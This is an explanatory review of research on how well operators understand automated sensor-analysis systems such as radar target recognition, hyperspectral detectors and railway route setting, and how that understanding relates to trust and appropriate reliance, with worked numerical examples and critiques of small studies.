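# How the understandability of automated sensor-analysis systems affects human trust and reliance

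## What are automated sensor-analysis systems, and what do trust and reliance mean?

An automated sensor-analysis system is software that turns raw sensor data into detections, classifications, tracks or warnings for a person to act on. Organisations use these systems because radars, sonars, cameras, satellites and medical scanners produce more data than people can read. The operator, who receives the output, may be an analyst, a pilot, a railway signaller, a technician or a radiologist. Operators decide what to do about a result, often without being able to follow how the software reached it. Researchers have studied for decades how people come to trust such automation and when they use it.

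In military image analysis, for example, an aircraft may carry a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a long-range radar that produces detailed images of the ground by day or night and through cloud. The images do not resemble photographs and are hard to interpret. Automatic target recognition is software that finds and classifies objects of interest in sensor imagery or signals. Here it searches each image for patches that could be objects, discards those that look like background and classifies the rest. The analyst sees none of these steps, only a red rectangle around a bright smudge. She examines the smudge's shape and surroundings, then either reports a vehicle or moves on.

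Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, recreated this job for twelve expert SAR analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some targets and some distractors. Red rectangles around certain objects represented the output of a simulated recognition system. The analysts clicked on every object they thought was a target. A hit is a correct report of a target, and the hit rate is the proportion of targets that the analyst marks. A false alarm is a report of a target that is not there, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of distractors that the analyst marks.

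The researchers defined the software's "reliability" as the share of its rectangles that enclosed a real target, so at 80% reliability, one rectangle in five enclosed something else. This measure doesn't count targets that the software left unmarked. An analyst who examines only the rectangles will miss those targets, even at 100% reliability.

Other sectors divide the work in much the same way, with software raising alerts and a person investigating them. Software advises clinicians in breast-cancer screening, and track-side monitors flag possible faults on passing trains for a technician to check. Navies have target recognition for hunting underwater mines. In *AI explainibility and acceptance; a case study for underwater mine hunting*, Richard, Habonneau and colleagues report that mine-warfare crews still hardly accept it, even though its performance approaches that of human experts. The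 paper attributes the resistance to the complexity of the system's decision-making. Some automation acts by itself. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed the Automated Route Setting system, which sets the routes for trains on parts of the British railway while a signaller watches and steps in when necessary.

In all these jobs, the operator can depend on the software by acting on its alerts and by choosing not to look where there are none.

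### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), whose terms much later research uses, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. An observer can see an analyst rely on the system's output, but somebody has to ask her whether she trusts the system.

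Lee and See relate trust to reliance using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs produce an attitude, the attitude produces an intention, and the intention produces behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. For example, an analyst believes that the software has found most of the vehicles so far, comes to trust it, intends to go by its rectangles, and then does so unless something gets in the way. Operators may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Their confidence in their own skill also affects whether they rely on it. People can also rely on a system without trusting it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who does not trust the bank's adviser but decides that following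 the advice is still the best option. An analyst with one hour to check several hundred images is in a similar position. This is why Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, warn against treating trust ratings as evidence that people rely on a system well.

Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Over-reliance means following wrong output. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned: the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Under-reliance means rejecting correct output, as when operators in some paper mills refused automated controllers and so undermined the benefit the controllers might have brought. (Lee and See's own words for the two failures are "misuse" and "disuse".)

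Appropriate reliance is following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The phrase appears in the subtitle of Lee and See's review, but Schemmer and colleagues point out that the review illustrates inappropriate reliance without explicitly defining appropriate reliance. The case-by-case definition above comes from later experiments on advice from AI systems, and even in that research, *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes the term as not well defined.

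Under an older definition, which Schemmer and colleagues trace through research on automation, reliance is appropriate when it gives the best joint performance of person and machine. This can conflict with the case-by-case definition. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and its operator 50%. To get the best joint performance, she should always follow the system, but by the case-by-case definition she would then over-rely on it once in every hundred cases.

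Schemmer and colleagues resolve this by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. If the system's errors have no detectable pattern, the operator can do no better than always follow it or never follow it, depending on which of them is right more often. If some errors are systematic, she may learn to recognise the conditions that produce them and override the system in those conditions. For example, an analyst who knows that radar software regularly mistakes farm machinery for military vehicles can accept its detections on a road and check those in a field more carefully.

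### Where understandability fits

That last example gives the main reason to think understandability matters. Balfe and colleagues define understandability as the ability to grasp what the system does, why it does it and how. An operator with this ability has a usable mental model, an internal picture of how the system works that lets her predict what it will do.

Understanding is something the operator has, while several related terms describe the system or its output. Transparency is what a design discloses about the system's state, reasoning, limits or uncertainty. Observability is how much the operator can see of what the system did to the data, beyond the result. A display that lets her go back from the rectangle to the unprocessed radar return is more observable than one that shows only the rectangle. An explanation describes how the system works in general or why it produced a particular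 output, for example by listing the features that led to the label "vehicle".

A designer can supply all of these and the operator may still not understand the system. Alarcon and Capiola (2025), in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, build their model of trust around this gap, separating the information a machine gives off from the user's perception of it. Their example is the deep neural network, a classifier that passes its input through many layers of weighted sums. There may be so many of these sums that a person could not make sense of them even if all of them were visible. Radar target recognition now uses the same kind of network. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, note that these networks are highly successful on benchmark datasets, but that there is concern about how they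 reach their decisions.

In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) relay a useful distinction between secret algorithms and merely complex ones. Disclosure makes a secret algorithm available for inspection but does little to explain a complex one, for which someone has to find a simpler account that is still accurate enough to use.

People can also come to understand a system with poor transparency. The British route-setting system does not show which route it will set next, so signallers use their experience and their knowledge of the system to judge when to intervene.

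Trust depends on more than understandability, which is one of nine components in the questionnaire that Balfe and colleagues put together from earlier research. The most important of the others are reliability, competence, predictability and faith. For a radar analyst, reliability might mean whether the software runs without breaking down and behaves consistently over time, which is different from the percentage of its rectangles that are correct. Competence is whether it seems able to find vehicles. Predictability is whether she can tell in advance what it will mark. Faith is whether she believes it will handle situations that may be new to it, such as a new type of terrain. The remaining components are robustness, feedback, dependability and personal attachment, which is how much operators like using the software.

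Lee and See group such components under three bases of trust. Performance is what the automation does, including its reliability and competence. Process is how the automation works, which includes its understandability. Operators tend to trust a system if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem able to achieve the operators' goals in the situation at hand. Purpose is why the designers built the automation, and it corresponds to faith. Lee and See's text lists predictability under performance, but their summary table at one point lists it under process.

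The bases of trust support one another. An operator can infer something about the process from watching the performance, and can estimate performance in a new situation from knowing the process. Drawing on research on trust between people, Lee and See argue that trust with several bases can be robust, while trust with only one can be volatile. An analyst who knows only her software's past performance has little other reason to trust it when it starts to perform worse. Lee and See also argue that trust matters most when complete understanding is impractical, because trust then guides reliance in place of knowledge. Trust and understanding are therefore partly substitutes, and better understanding could in principle lower an operator's trust if she learns that the algorithm does not suit her task.

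### Two measures of appropriate reliance

One way to score reliance is to count how often people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this count doesn't separate people who changed their answer because of the advice from people who would have given the same answer without it. An analyst who would have called an object a vehicle without the software is still counted as following its correct advice. It also matters ethically whether a system's wrong advice led a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis or whether the doctor would have missed the cancer anyway.

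Their remedy is to record a judgement before the advice arrives. The person decides alone, sees the advice and then decides again. Cases in which the first judgement already agrees with the advice drop out, and the measures come from the disagreements:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong judgements that the person corrects by following correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right judgements that the person keeps against wrong advice.

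Both measures range from 0 to 1, and an operator who always distinguished good advice from bad would score 1 on each. Suppose an analyst and her software disagree about 60 objects.

| First judgement | Software's advice | What the analyst does | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct reliance on the software | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her judgement | Under-reliance | 10 |
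| Right | Wrong | Keeps her judgement | Correct self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Over-reliance | 12 |

Her relative AI reliance is 30 out of 40, or 0.75, so she takes most of the good advice. Her relative self-reliance is 8 out of 20, or 0.40, so she also takes most of the bad advice.

The analyst changed her mind in 42 of the 60 cases, or 70%. Someone who could not tell the two apart and changed their mind at random at the same rate would score about 0.70 and 0.30 and get 34 answers right. The analyst got 38 right, so her ability to tell them apart added four right answers. In general, the two scores of someone who follows at random add up to 1 no matter how often they follow, so a high score on one measure means little without the other.

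Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also compare the result with what the person or the software would have achieved alone and with the best possible combination of their information. Alone, the analyst would have been right on 20 of the disputed objects and the software on 40. With the software's help, she was right on 38, which is much better than she would have done alone but slightly worse than if she had accepted every rectangle. The best possible combination would be right on somewhere between 40 and 60, because some of the software's errors may be impossible for anyone to notice.

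The numbers in the example are invented, but real people also often follow wrong advice. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% of cases with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Researchers have adopted the two measures quickly but haven't settled on them. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used these measures and ten used a simpler count of right and wrong final answers. The measures also fit sensor work imperfectly because they depend on a first judgement, which analysts don't make if their screens show the rectangles from the start. Having to commit to an answer first may also change how people treat the advice. Finally, 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices. In *Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image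 Utility*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues found striking differences between how professional SAR analysts and novices search an image, so results from novices may not apply to professionals.

### More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it

Lee and See call trust "calibrated" when it matches a system's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities and may lead to over-reliance, while distrust falls short of them and may lead to under-reliance. Beyond matching capability overall, trust should change when capability changes and be specific to particular functions and conditions. For example, an analyst might reasonably trust a system's results over open desert but doubt the same system's results over a town.

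Trust can be calibrated only if someone can establish the right answer. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that calibration suits well-defined problems and that researchers have stretched it to decisions where the goals and options are unclear. Whether a smudge is a vehicle is a well-defined question, even if the analyst learns the answer weeks later or never. A commander deciding what to do about the vehicle often faces unclear goals and options, and in those cases well-calibrated trust in the software helps little.

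Within those limits, a design does harm if it raises trust in a poor system and may do good if it lowers that trust. Even an appropriate change in trust does not make people better at telling targets from distractors. Setter and colleagues told their analysts how reliable the rectangles were before each set of images. With 80% reliability, the hit rate was 0.71, compared with 0.576 on comparable images without rectangles, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from 0.177 to 0.273. With 33% reliability, the hit rate fell from 0.659 to 0.524 and the false-alarm rate from 0.258 to 0.208. The researchers also computed d′, which measures the ability to tell targets from distractors separately from the readiness to answer "target", and found that reliability had no significant effect on the change in d′. The analysts had become more willing to report targets when the software was good and less willing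 when it was bad. With only twelve analysts, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in ability. The analysts were also told how reliable the software was, whereas an operator who isn't told has to work it out from experience or from some understanding of how the software reaches its results.

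## Why are the results of these systems hard for people to follow?

An operator deciding when to rely on a system has to start from what is on her screen. The software has already processed the sensor data in several steps before it displays a result. Each step discards some information or assumes something about the scene, and the final result rarely shows what was discarded or assumed.

Hyperspectral imaging is a useful example because its mathematics can be simple and researchers have studied its users. A hyperspectral camera on an aircraft or satellite measures the light from each patch of ground in hundreds of narrow wavelength bands, from visible light into the infrared. Each patch becomes one pixel, and its readings form the pixel's spectrum. Materials reflect the bands in different proportions, so software can compare each spectrum with a library of known spectra and report a match,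 such as a particular vehicle paint.

### Each step discards or assumes something

The first step is calibration. At each wavelength, the camera records roughly this:

light recorded = light falling on the ground × reflectance

The software identifies a material by its reflectance, the fraction of light the material sends back, so it has to remove the effect of the illumination. Shaw and Burke (2003), in *Spectral Imaging for Remote Sensing*, explain why dividing by the illumination is not enough. The atmosphere absorbs some sunlight on the way down and some reflected light on the way up. It also scatters some sunlight into the camera before it reaches the ground, and it fills shadows with bluish light from the sky. The amount of water vapour varies with place and time, and it differs tenfold between the two example atmospheres that Shaw and Burke plot.

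The software therefore depends on an estimate of the atmosphere. The detector in Kolodner's *An Automated Target Detection System for Hyperspectral Imaging Sensors* uses a weather forecast or weather-balloon readings to adjust the library spectra to the conditions of the flight. Other methods need measurements of known objects that somebody picks out by hand in the image. Beisley (2012) calls this impractical for a mobile, real-time system in *Spectral Detection of Human Skin in VIS-SWIR Hyperspectral Imagery Without Radiometric Calibration*. If the estimate is wrong, every spectrum in the image is slightly wrong, but a reported match looks the same as it would with a good estimate.

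The software then filters out bands in which water vapour absorbs so much light that the readings are unreliable. This is sensible, but it also removes any feature in those bands that would distinguish a material from others. Software on the aircraft may also apply a cruder filter. Morison and Woods (2016) point out in *Opening up the Black Box of Sensor Processing Algorithms through New Visualizations* that sensors often collect more data than the communication link can carry, so software close to the sensor selects which data to send first.

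The software then scores each remaining pixel for its resemblance to a target, and a detection threshold determines which scores count as detections. In *Automatic Target Recognition*, the report of a study for the US Air Force, Dougherty (2005) explains that a more permissive threshold finds more targets but produces more false alarms, while a stricter one does the reverse. The balance also changes with the scene, because the same software performs worse in complicated surroundings and even worse against camouflage. At the time of the study, recognition software for one common type of radar image produced up to a hundred times too many false alarms to screen everything that a single Global Hawk surveillance drone could collect. Whoever sets the threshold also decides how many real targets the analyst will never hear about. Dougherty notes that the developer sets it, although in well-designed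 systems the user does.

### A spectral match reduces a whole spectrum to one number

The spectral angle mapper is a standard way to score a hyperspectral match. It treats a spectrum as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each band, and measures the angle between the pixel's arrow x and a reference arrow r from the library:

cos θ = x·r / (|x||r|)

Here x·r is the sum of the products of corresponding readings, and |x|, the length of the arrow, is the square root of the sum of its squared readings. An angle of 0° is a perfect match. Reflectance is never negative, so the worst possible angle is 90°.

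Suppose a camera has only three bands and one pixel reads x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). The library's entry for a military vehicle paint is r = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3). Then x·r and |x||r| are both 0.28, so the cosine is 1 and the angle is 0°. The match is perfect even though the library paint is half as bright as the pixel.

The spectral angle mapper is designed to ignore brightness. Shaw and Burke show 114 pixels of a single vehicle paint in one scene, whose spectra have much the same shape but differ considerably in brightness. A method that compared brightness directly might reject many of them. However, the spectral angle mapper cannot distinguish two materials whose spectra have the same proportions but different brightness, such as a dark grey and a light grey that are each even across the spectrum.

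Suppose the library also contains a harmless roofing material with the spectrum (0.2, 0.4, 0.5). Its angle to x is about 5.1°. If the threshold is 6°, x matches both the paint and the roofing. The table also includes two pixels that differ from x only in the third band.

| Pixel | Angle to the paint | Angle to the roofing |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.60) | 0° | 5.1° |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.54) | 2.9° | 2.2° |
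| (0.2, 0.4, 0.50) | 5.1° | 0° |

All three pixels pass the threshold for the paint. If the screen shows only whether the paint is present, the analyst sees three identical marks, even though one of the pixels matches the roofing exactly. A screen that shows only the best match would label that pixel as roofing, but it would not show how close the second-best match was. A reading 10% lower in one band, which a poor estimate of water vapour might cause, is enough to change the best match from paint to roofing.

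Real spectra have hundreds of bands, which makes a single angle harder to interpret. For example, a pixel might reflect half the light in each of 200 bands, while a reference reflects a quarter in five of those bands and half in the rest. A spectroscopist might see those five bands as proof that the materials differ, but the angle between the spectra is about 4.5°, well within the threshold. A small disagreement in every band could produce the same angle, so an analyst who saw only the number would not know whether the spectra differed greatly in a few bands or slightly in all of them.

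Three kinds of target cause particular trouble, according to Morison and Woods:

- A weak target is hard to distinguish from its background. For example, it may be too small to fill a pixel. If the paint above shares a pixel equally with soil that reads (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), the mixture is about 13° from the paint, and the software reports nothing.
- A masked target has some background material hiding it, such as mud on the paint.
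- A confusor is a background material that resembles the target, like the roofing.

The confusor appears on the screen as a detection, while weak and masked targets often don't appear. Relaxing the threshold to include them isn't practical, because hyperspectral data can contain millions of weak detections.

### Fusion can count the same evidence twice

Many systems combine detections before anyone sees them. Tracking software joins detections from successive scans into a path, assuming that they come from one moving object. When two vehicles pass close together, the software may swap them and still draw two smooth paths. Fusion software combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate, and often assumes that the reports are independent.

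Suppose there is a 1% chance that a barn contains a missile launcher, or odds of 1 to 99. A radar report arrives that is 20 times as likely if the launcher is there as if it isn't. This multiplies the odds by 20, giving 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. A second report of the same strength from an independent source multiplies the odds by 20 again, giving 400 to 99, or about 80%.

But the second report may have come from someone who had looked at the same radar image. Then it adds nothing, and the right answer is still about 17%. Software that treats the two reports as independent will show 80% in both cases. An operator who sees only the 80%, and not where each report came from, can't tell whether she has two pieces of evidence or one counted twice. That difference could easily decide whether she acts or asks for another look.

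Most real cases lie between full independence and complete duplication. *Robust Hyperspectral Detection* (2017) proposes combining several detection algorithms because often no single one is best across different scenes and targets. This may well improve the results, but algorithms that process the same image share any error in its calibration. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate sensors.

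Fusion can also be hard to follow for operators who are used to combining reports in their heads. Atoyan, Robert and Duquet (2011), in *Uncertainties in complex dynamic environments*, argue that when the software reasons differently from such an operator, its reasoning can become a black box to her. The output may also contain a kind of uncertainty that the original reports did not. For example, the software may give a 40% chance that an aircraft is hostile and a 60% chance that it is friendly when no single source reported anything like this.

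### Classification depends on a library, and the display may show one bit

Library-based software classifies an object by finding the stored entry that most resembles it. (Hyperspectral systems detect and classify an object in one step, by matching its spectrum.) The software can name an object correctly only if the library contains it. Dougherty explains that for radar and camera images, the library has to cover each target from different angles, in different configurations and against different backgrounds, and that recognition is only as good as that coverage. If the library shows a vehicle only with its hatch closed, the software may misidentify it or fail to identify it when the hatch is open.

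The display is the last step, and it may discard more information than all the others. In the hyperspectral system that Morison and Woods studied, the software computed how closely a huge number of spectra matched references, then reduced the results to one bit for each point on the ground, indicating whether a material of interest was present. Users asked for a confidence scale, but Morison and Woods think a bit or two more would change little, since the analyst still wouldn't see the competing materials or the detections that fell just short. Displays that show more can also fail. Dougherty complains that the interfaces of the time "often substitute one type of confusion for another" and cites this as one reason image analysts resisted the technology.

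### Checking alerts is harder than it sounds

Morison and Woods set out four weaknesses in "alert/investigate", the usual justification for sparse displays, in which the software only has to raise alerts because a person will investigate them. They analysed the hyperspectral system's code and observed and interviewed eight people who worked with it, to compare what people believed about the software with what it did. Five were ordinary users. One was a "power user" with a background in mathematics, who knew how the algorithm worked but had a limited grasp of why it performed particular calculations. Two were spectral scientists, who knew the theory but not every detail of how the code implemented it. People in every role overestimated how well they understood the algorithm.

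The first weakness is that the system does little to help analysts corroborate an answer by finding other evidence that would confirm or reject it. To corroborate an alert for vehicle paint, an analyst needs to know what else the material might be and what could have caused a false alert. The software presents its best answer, perhaps with a confidence score, and leaves out the alternatives. The analysts relied instead on other clues, such as the number and order of the alerts and their own knowledge of the area.

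Such systems are also brittle. They help with strong, familiar targets but much less with weak, masked or unfamiliar ones, where analysts need help most. Data that match nothing in the library are set aside for later analysis, but new data keep arriving and analysts rarely return to the old.

Low observability makes both problems worse. When an alert turns out to be false, the analyst has few ways to find out whether the cause was the calibration, the threshold or a confusor missing from the library. The system never shows her the targets it misses, so she can't learn from them, and almost all the errors she sees are false alarms.

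The fourth weakness, poor mental models, follows from the others. Some of the five users had theories about how the algorithm worked, but all of these theories were wrong, and this affected their analysis. In one case, analysts had different ideas about how the software had produced the same output, so they gave different weight to the figures that came with each result and drew different conclusions.

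This is good evidence that the weaknesses occur and affect experts as well as ordinary users, but much weaker evidence of how common they are. Morison and Woods studied eight people and one system, did not count how many decisions went wrong, and were arguing for their own display, which shows the degrees of match.

### The raw data are hard to check by eye

An analyst who doubts an alert can look at the original data, which was the only check available in the hyperspectral system. This works well for photographs, but other sensors record things that people never see. A radar image shows how strongly surfaces reflect a radio pulse, so a smooth road can look black and the corner of a metal box bright, whatever their colours. In sonar, an object's shape may be clearer from the acoustic shadow behind it than from its own echo. Dougherty reports that the Air Force preferred to use Global Hawk's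 camera by day and its infrared sensor by night, because human analysts wanted high resolution, and used its radar only when no other sensor could collect data.

Hyperspectral results are hard to follow because the data have so many dimensions. A screen can show three bands at a time as red, green and blue, a few weighted combinations of bands, or the full spectrum of one pixel as a graph. *Interactive visualization of hyperspectral images on a hyperbolic disk* (2011) argues that these usual displays give users little feel for the full data. An analyst can look at any part of the data but can't see the whole space in which the software made its comparison.

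Collecting more data may not make results easier to follow. Schaffner (2016), in *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems*, proposes comparing surveillance operations by their "understanding-to-data ratio", modeled on a radio's signal-to-noise ratio. "Understanding" means how precisely someone has defined the question the operation should answer, not how well an operator understands the software. Asking whether there is a vehicle at a location scores higher on understanding than asking what is going on there. "Data" means the amount and variety of what the sensors collect.

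A radar that warns of incoming missiles has a high ratio because it uses a few echoes to answer one narrow question in one setting. The ratio is low for a drone that sends back video from anywhere in the world for analysts who want to know about anything important. Adding data lowers the ratio unless the question also becomes better defined, and a lower ratio makes the operation harder to automate.

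Schaffner also gives an example from home security. A contact switch on a window detects only whether the window is open, so the owner knows what an alarm means. A video camera can send an alert whenever something moves, but the owner then has to check the pictures to see whether it was a burglar or a cat. This alert is easy to automate because it only detects movement, which isn't what the owner really wants to know. In military systems too, the less clearly an alert relates to what the operator needs to know, the more she has to work out for herself.

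Nobody can calculate the ratio as a number. The amount and variety of data have established measures, but Schaffner admits that understanding has few. The ratio is best used to rank operations that clearly differ, as the examples do. Schaffner also predicted that artificial intelligence would be unable to make sense of open-ended scenes for the foreseeable future. That was a judgement about the technology of 2016, and the point about vague questions doesn't depend on it.

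### Neural networks remove the reference that an expert could look up

An expert with full access to a spectral-angle system can trace a bad match, such as roofing mistaken for paint, because every number is a reflectance in a particular band and every reference is a named material. A deep neural network has no list of named reference materials, only the weights in its layers of sums, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples.

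The network may also classify by features that a person would never use. *Planning for Mistakes*, a text on errors in machine learning, describes image models that label dogs in snow as wolves and fail to identify cows on a beach. The training photographs tended to show each animal against a typical background, and the models relied on the background. Similarly, if most of the radar training images of a certain tank came from one test range, a network might partly be recognising the ground there.

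An analyst would have trouble noticing that the gravel around a vehicle had caused an error, because she would check a doubtful detection by examining the vehicle's shape. The errors would be systematic, so in principle she could learn when to override the network, but only if somebody gave her a reason to look at the gravel. Attribution maps, which mark the parts of an input that most influenced the output, are one attempt to expose this kind of reliance on background features.

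### Organisations also make systems hard to follow

Secrecy can make a system's results hard to follow even if its method is simple. A supplier may keep its algorithm or training data as a trade secret. An air force may classify its library of target signatures, so that even the people who use the software don't know which vehicles it can recognise.

Knowledge of how a system works also gets lost unintentionally. Morison and Woods were surprised to find that even mathematically trained staff who managed and updated the algorithms had gaps in their understanding. They attributed these gaps to the original developers moving on, incomplete and outdated documentation, and continued adjustments to the software by other people. Several versions of the algorithm existed and gave different results. The developers' assumptions about how people would use the output rarely matched actual use, and the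 people making decisions didn't know about those assumptions.

An update to a system can invalidate the data and experience gathered with the earlier version. Dougherty describes a programme that collected an expensive library of target signatures with a development version of its sensor. The manufacturer then changed the sensor for production, and the software recognised targets less well with the new one, although the library had not changed. An operator's mental model can also go out of date. After an update, she may keep doubting results that are now sound, or accepting ones that have become unreliable, with nothing on the screen to warn her. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that organisations update their policies and processes as the technology changes, but this would help only if somebody tells them about the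 changes.

### Complexity is only part of the explanation

People can misunderstand a system even when its calculations are simple. The spectral angle has a one-line formula that anyone who remembers some trigonometry can work out by hand, yet people whose job was to interpret its results had the wrong idea of how the software worked. They had little information to work from, because the angles were not on their screens. Complexity, which Richard and colleagues blame for mine-warfare crews' resistance to target recognition, therefore does not explain every case.

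A reasonable objection is that the spectral angle was only the core of that system. Such software typically also prepares the data, selects references and applies thresholds, and the combination may be complicated even if every part is simple. Morison and Woods did not run the experiment that would settle this, which would compare analysts who see the angles with analysts who use the same software without seeing them. Still, much of the information the analysts lacked was simple, such as the size of the angle, the second-best match and the position of the threshold. The software had all of this before it reduced the result to a yes or no.

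The complexity of the algorithms is only part of the problem. Simpler ones might not be much less accurate. *Is there a best hyperspectral detection algorithm?* concludes that simple detectors, properly used, may perform acceptably in practical applications. But if a simple detector displays only a yes or no, the analyst still has to guess the reason for the result.

Revealing the calculation is not enough either. *Visualizing Ubiquitously Sensed Measures of Motor Ability* (2020), a study of software that uses sensors to assess how well patients move, found that showing clinicians the algorithm's decision process did not help them make their own decisions, because people and algorithms decide in different ways. It suggests giving clinicians context instead, such as problems with data quality. A hyperspectral analyst might similarly be warned that the atmospheric estimate is poor over a particular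 valley, which would help her more than the formula for the angle.

Complexity matters more with neural networks than with spectral-angle systems. The designer of a spectral-angle system could display the missing facts right away, but the designer of a network would first have to find a simpler account of what it does and check that the account is true.

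## Do operators who understand a system trust it more and intervene less?

Morison and Woods showed that analysts can misunderstand their software, but they had no comparable group who understood it. Railway signalling allows a better comparison, because different signallers work at the same workstation with the same automation and nearly the same traffic. Balfe and colleagues used this to look for a link between what signallers think of the Automated Route Setting system and how often they overrule it.

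The system sets routes from the timetable and decides which train goes first when trains are late. A signaller who expects a poor decision can set the route manually before the system does, or disable the automation over one section of track. Signallers rarely switch the system off completely, so how much they intervene indicates how much they rely on it.

### Signallers who said they understood the system intervened less

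The researchers observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All were men who had worked with the system for at least five years. Each of the 24 observations lasted 90 minutes and began at 4:30 p.m., so that the trains passing through a workstation would be almost the same each time. Every five seconds, the observer recorded whether the signaller was monitoring the screens, intervening, planning, communicating or having "quiet time", which meant doing something unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea.

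On average, the signallers spent 48% of their time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on quiet time. Individual shares ranged from 1% to 19% for intervening and from 4% to 66% for quiet time, although only three of the observations involved more than minor disruption.

After the observation, each signaller rated his agreement with 19 statements on a five-point scale. Eighteen covered the questionnaire's nine components of trust, and the last was "I trust ARS". The researchers excluded repeat observations and two disrupted ones, which left 19 people. They then ranked the signallers within each workstation and compared the answers of the eight who intervened least with those of the five who intervened most. They expected those who intervened least to report more trust.

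The two groups differed on seven statements. The t value is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard error of that difference. With 13 people, a t value above about 2.2 or below about -2.2 is significant at the usual 5% level.

| Statement, in brief | Who agreed more | t |
|---|---|---|
| I understand how the system works | Low interveners | 2.851 |
| I understand why it makes its decisions | Low interveners | 2.782 |
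| I trust it | Low interveners | 2.478 |
| I can rely on it to function as it should | Low interveners | 2.434 |
| It gives explicit information on its intended actions | Low interveners | 2.385 |
| I feel certain it will cope, even without a reason to expect so | Low interveners | 2.373 |
| It is very unpredictable | High interveners | −2.337 |

Signallers who monitored a lot gave similar answers about the automation to those who monitored little. Signallers with more quiet time agreed more strongly that it is easy to understand what the system does, and had more confidence in its decisions when they were unsure themselves. Even so, no signaller left his workstation for as long as three minutes. Signallers may watch the screens mainly to stay aware of their area, whatever they think of the automation.

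Balfe and colleagues propose that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability and competence in real safety-critical systems, contrary to most laboratory research. Their data can't support this ranking. The signallers all agreed that the system performs well under normal conditions and tended to disagree strongly that it performs well under disruption. When everyone gives similar ratings, the ratings can't distinguish signallers who intervene more from those who intervene less, even if competence matters a great deal to both groups. Laboratory researchers can detect the effect of reliability because they deliberately vary it, but that effect would be hidden among people who all use the same system.

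### Thirteen signallers can't show what understanding does

If the researchers tested all 19 statements against monitoring, intervention and quiet time, they made 57 comparisons. About three would be significant by chance alone, but they found nine, all in the direction they expected. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but more plausible than these counts suggest, because the same few people answered every question. One or two unusually contented signallers in the low group could have shifted the results for several statements together.

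No single result is strong. The largest t value is for understanding how the system works, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 1.6% of the time. A standard correction for testing 19 statements would lower the threshold for significance to about 0.3%. With groups this small, a difference has to exceed one and a quarter standard deviations to reach significance even without the correction, so the differences that do are probably overestimated.

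The measure of behaviour is also shaky. The researchers observed one signaller twice at the same workstation, on two days when everything reportedly ran smoothly, and he intervened much more on one day than on the other. They could not explain why. A single 90-minute session may therefore put people in the wrong group.

Understanding was entirely self-reported, and people can feel that they understand a system when they don't. In the table, the low interveners agreed more than the high interveners that the system gives explicit information on its intended actions, even though it does not show its next route. They may have been better at getting information out of it, since signallers can query it through the keyboard. But signallers who like the system may also agree with anything favourable about it, including that they understand it.

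The link, if it is real, could have several explanations. Signallers who understand the system may intervene less because they can predict that it will do the right thing. Or they may understand it better because they leave it alone and see more of its decisions. The customs signallers learn at their centre could also explain the link. The researchers chose centres where use of the automation was reportedly low, high or variable, and a centre that encourages its use may also train people to understand it.

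Nobody judged whether the interventions were right, which is the most important gap in this evidence. Balfe and colleagues class interventions as under-reliance, but a signaller who corrects a poor decision is relying on the system appropriately. Suppose two signallers each face ten poor routing decisions. One intervenes 12 times and corrects all ten, while the other intervenes three times and corrects three. The second intervenes much less but does the job worse. Balfe and colleagues acknowledge that their method records what signallers do but not why, and that some may step in early to prevent trouble.

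Route setting also differs from sensor analysis in how easily people can check the output. A signaller can compare the system's action with the timetable and watch its effect on the trains, whereas an operator of sensor-analysis software receives a claim about something she usually can't see, and may never learn whether it was true. Signallers are therefore much better placed to learn how their automation behaves. *A framework to support human factors of automation in railway intelligent infrastructure*, by Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues, nevertheless cites the route-setting system as an example of automation that people do not understand consistently. Sensor analysts get less feedback, so they are unlikely to understand their systems more consistently than signallers do.

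Two points still apply to sensor analysis. An operator who can step in at any time has to predict what the automation will do, whether it sets routes or labels vehicles. Experienced people with the same software and nearly the same workload can rely on it to very different degrees, so an organisation can't tell from the software alone how its staff will use it.

### Technicians check alarms against what they know about the railway

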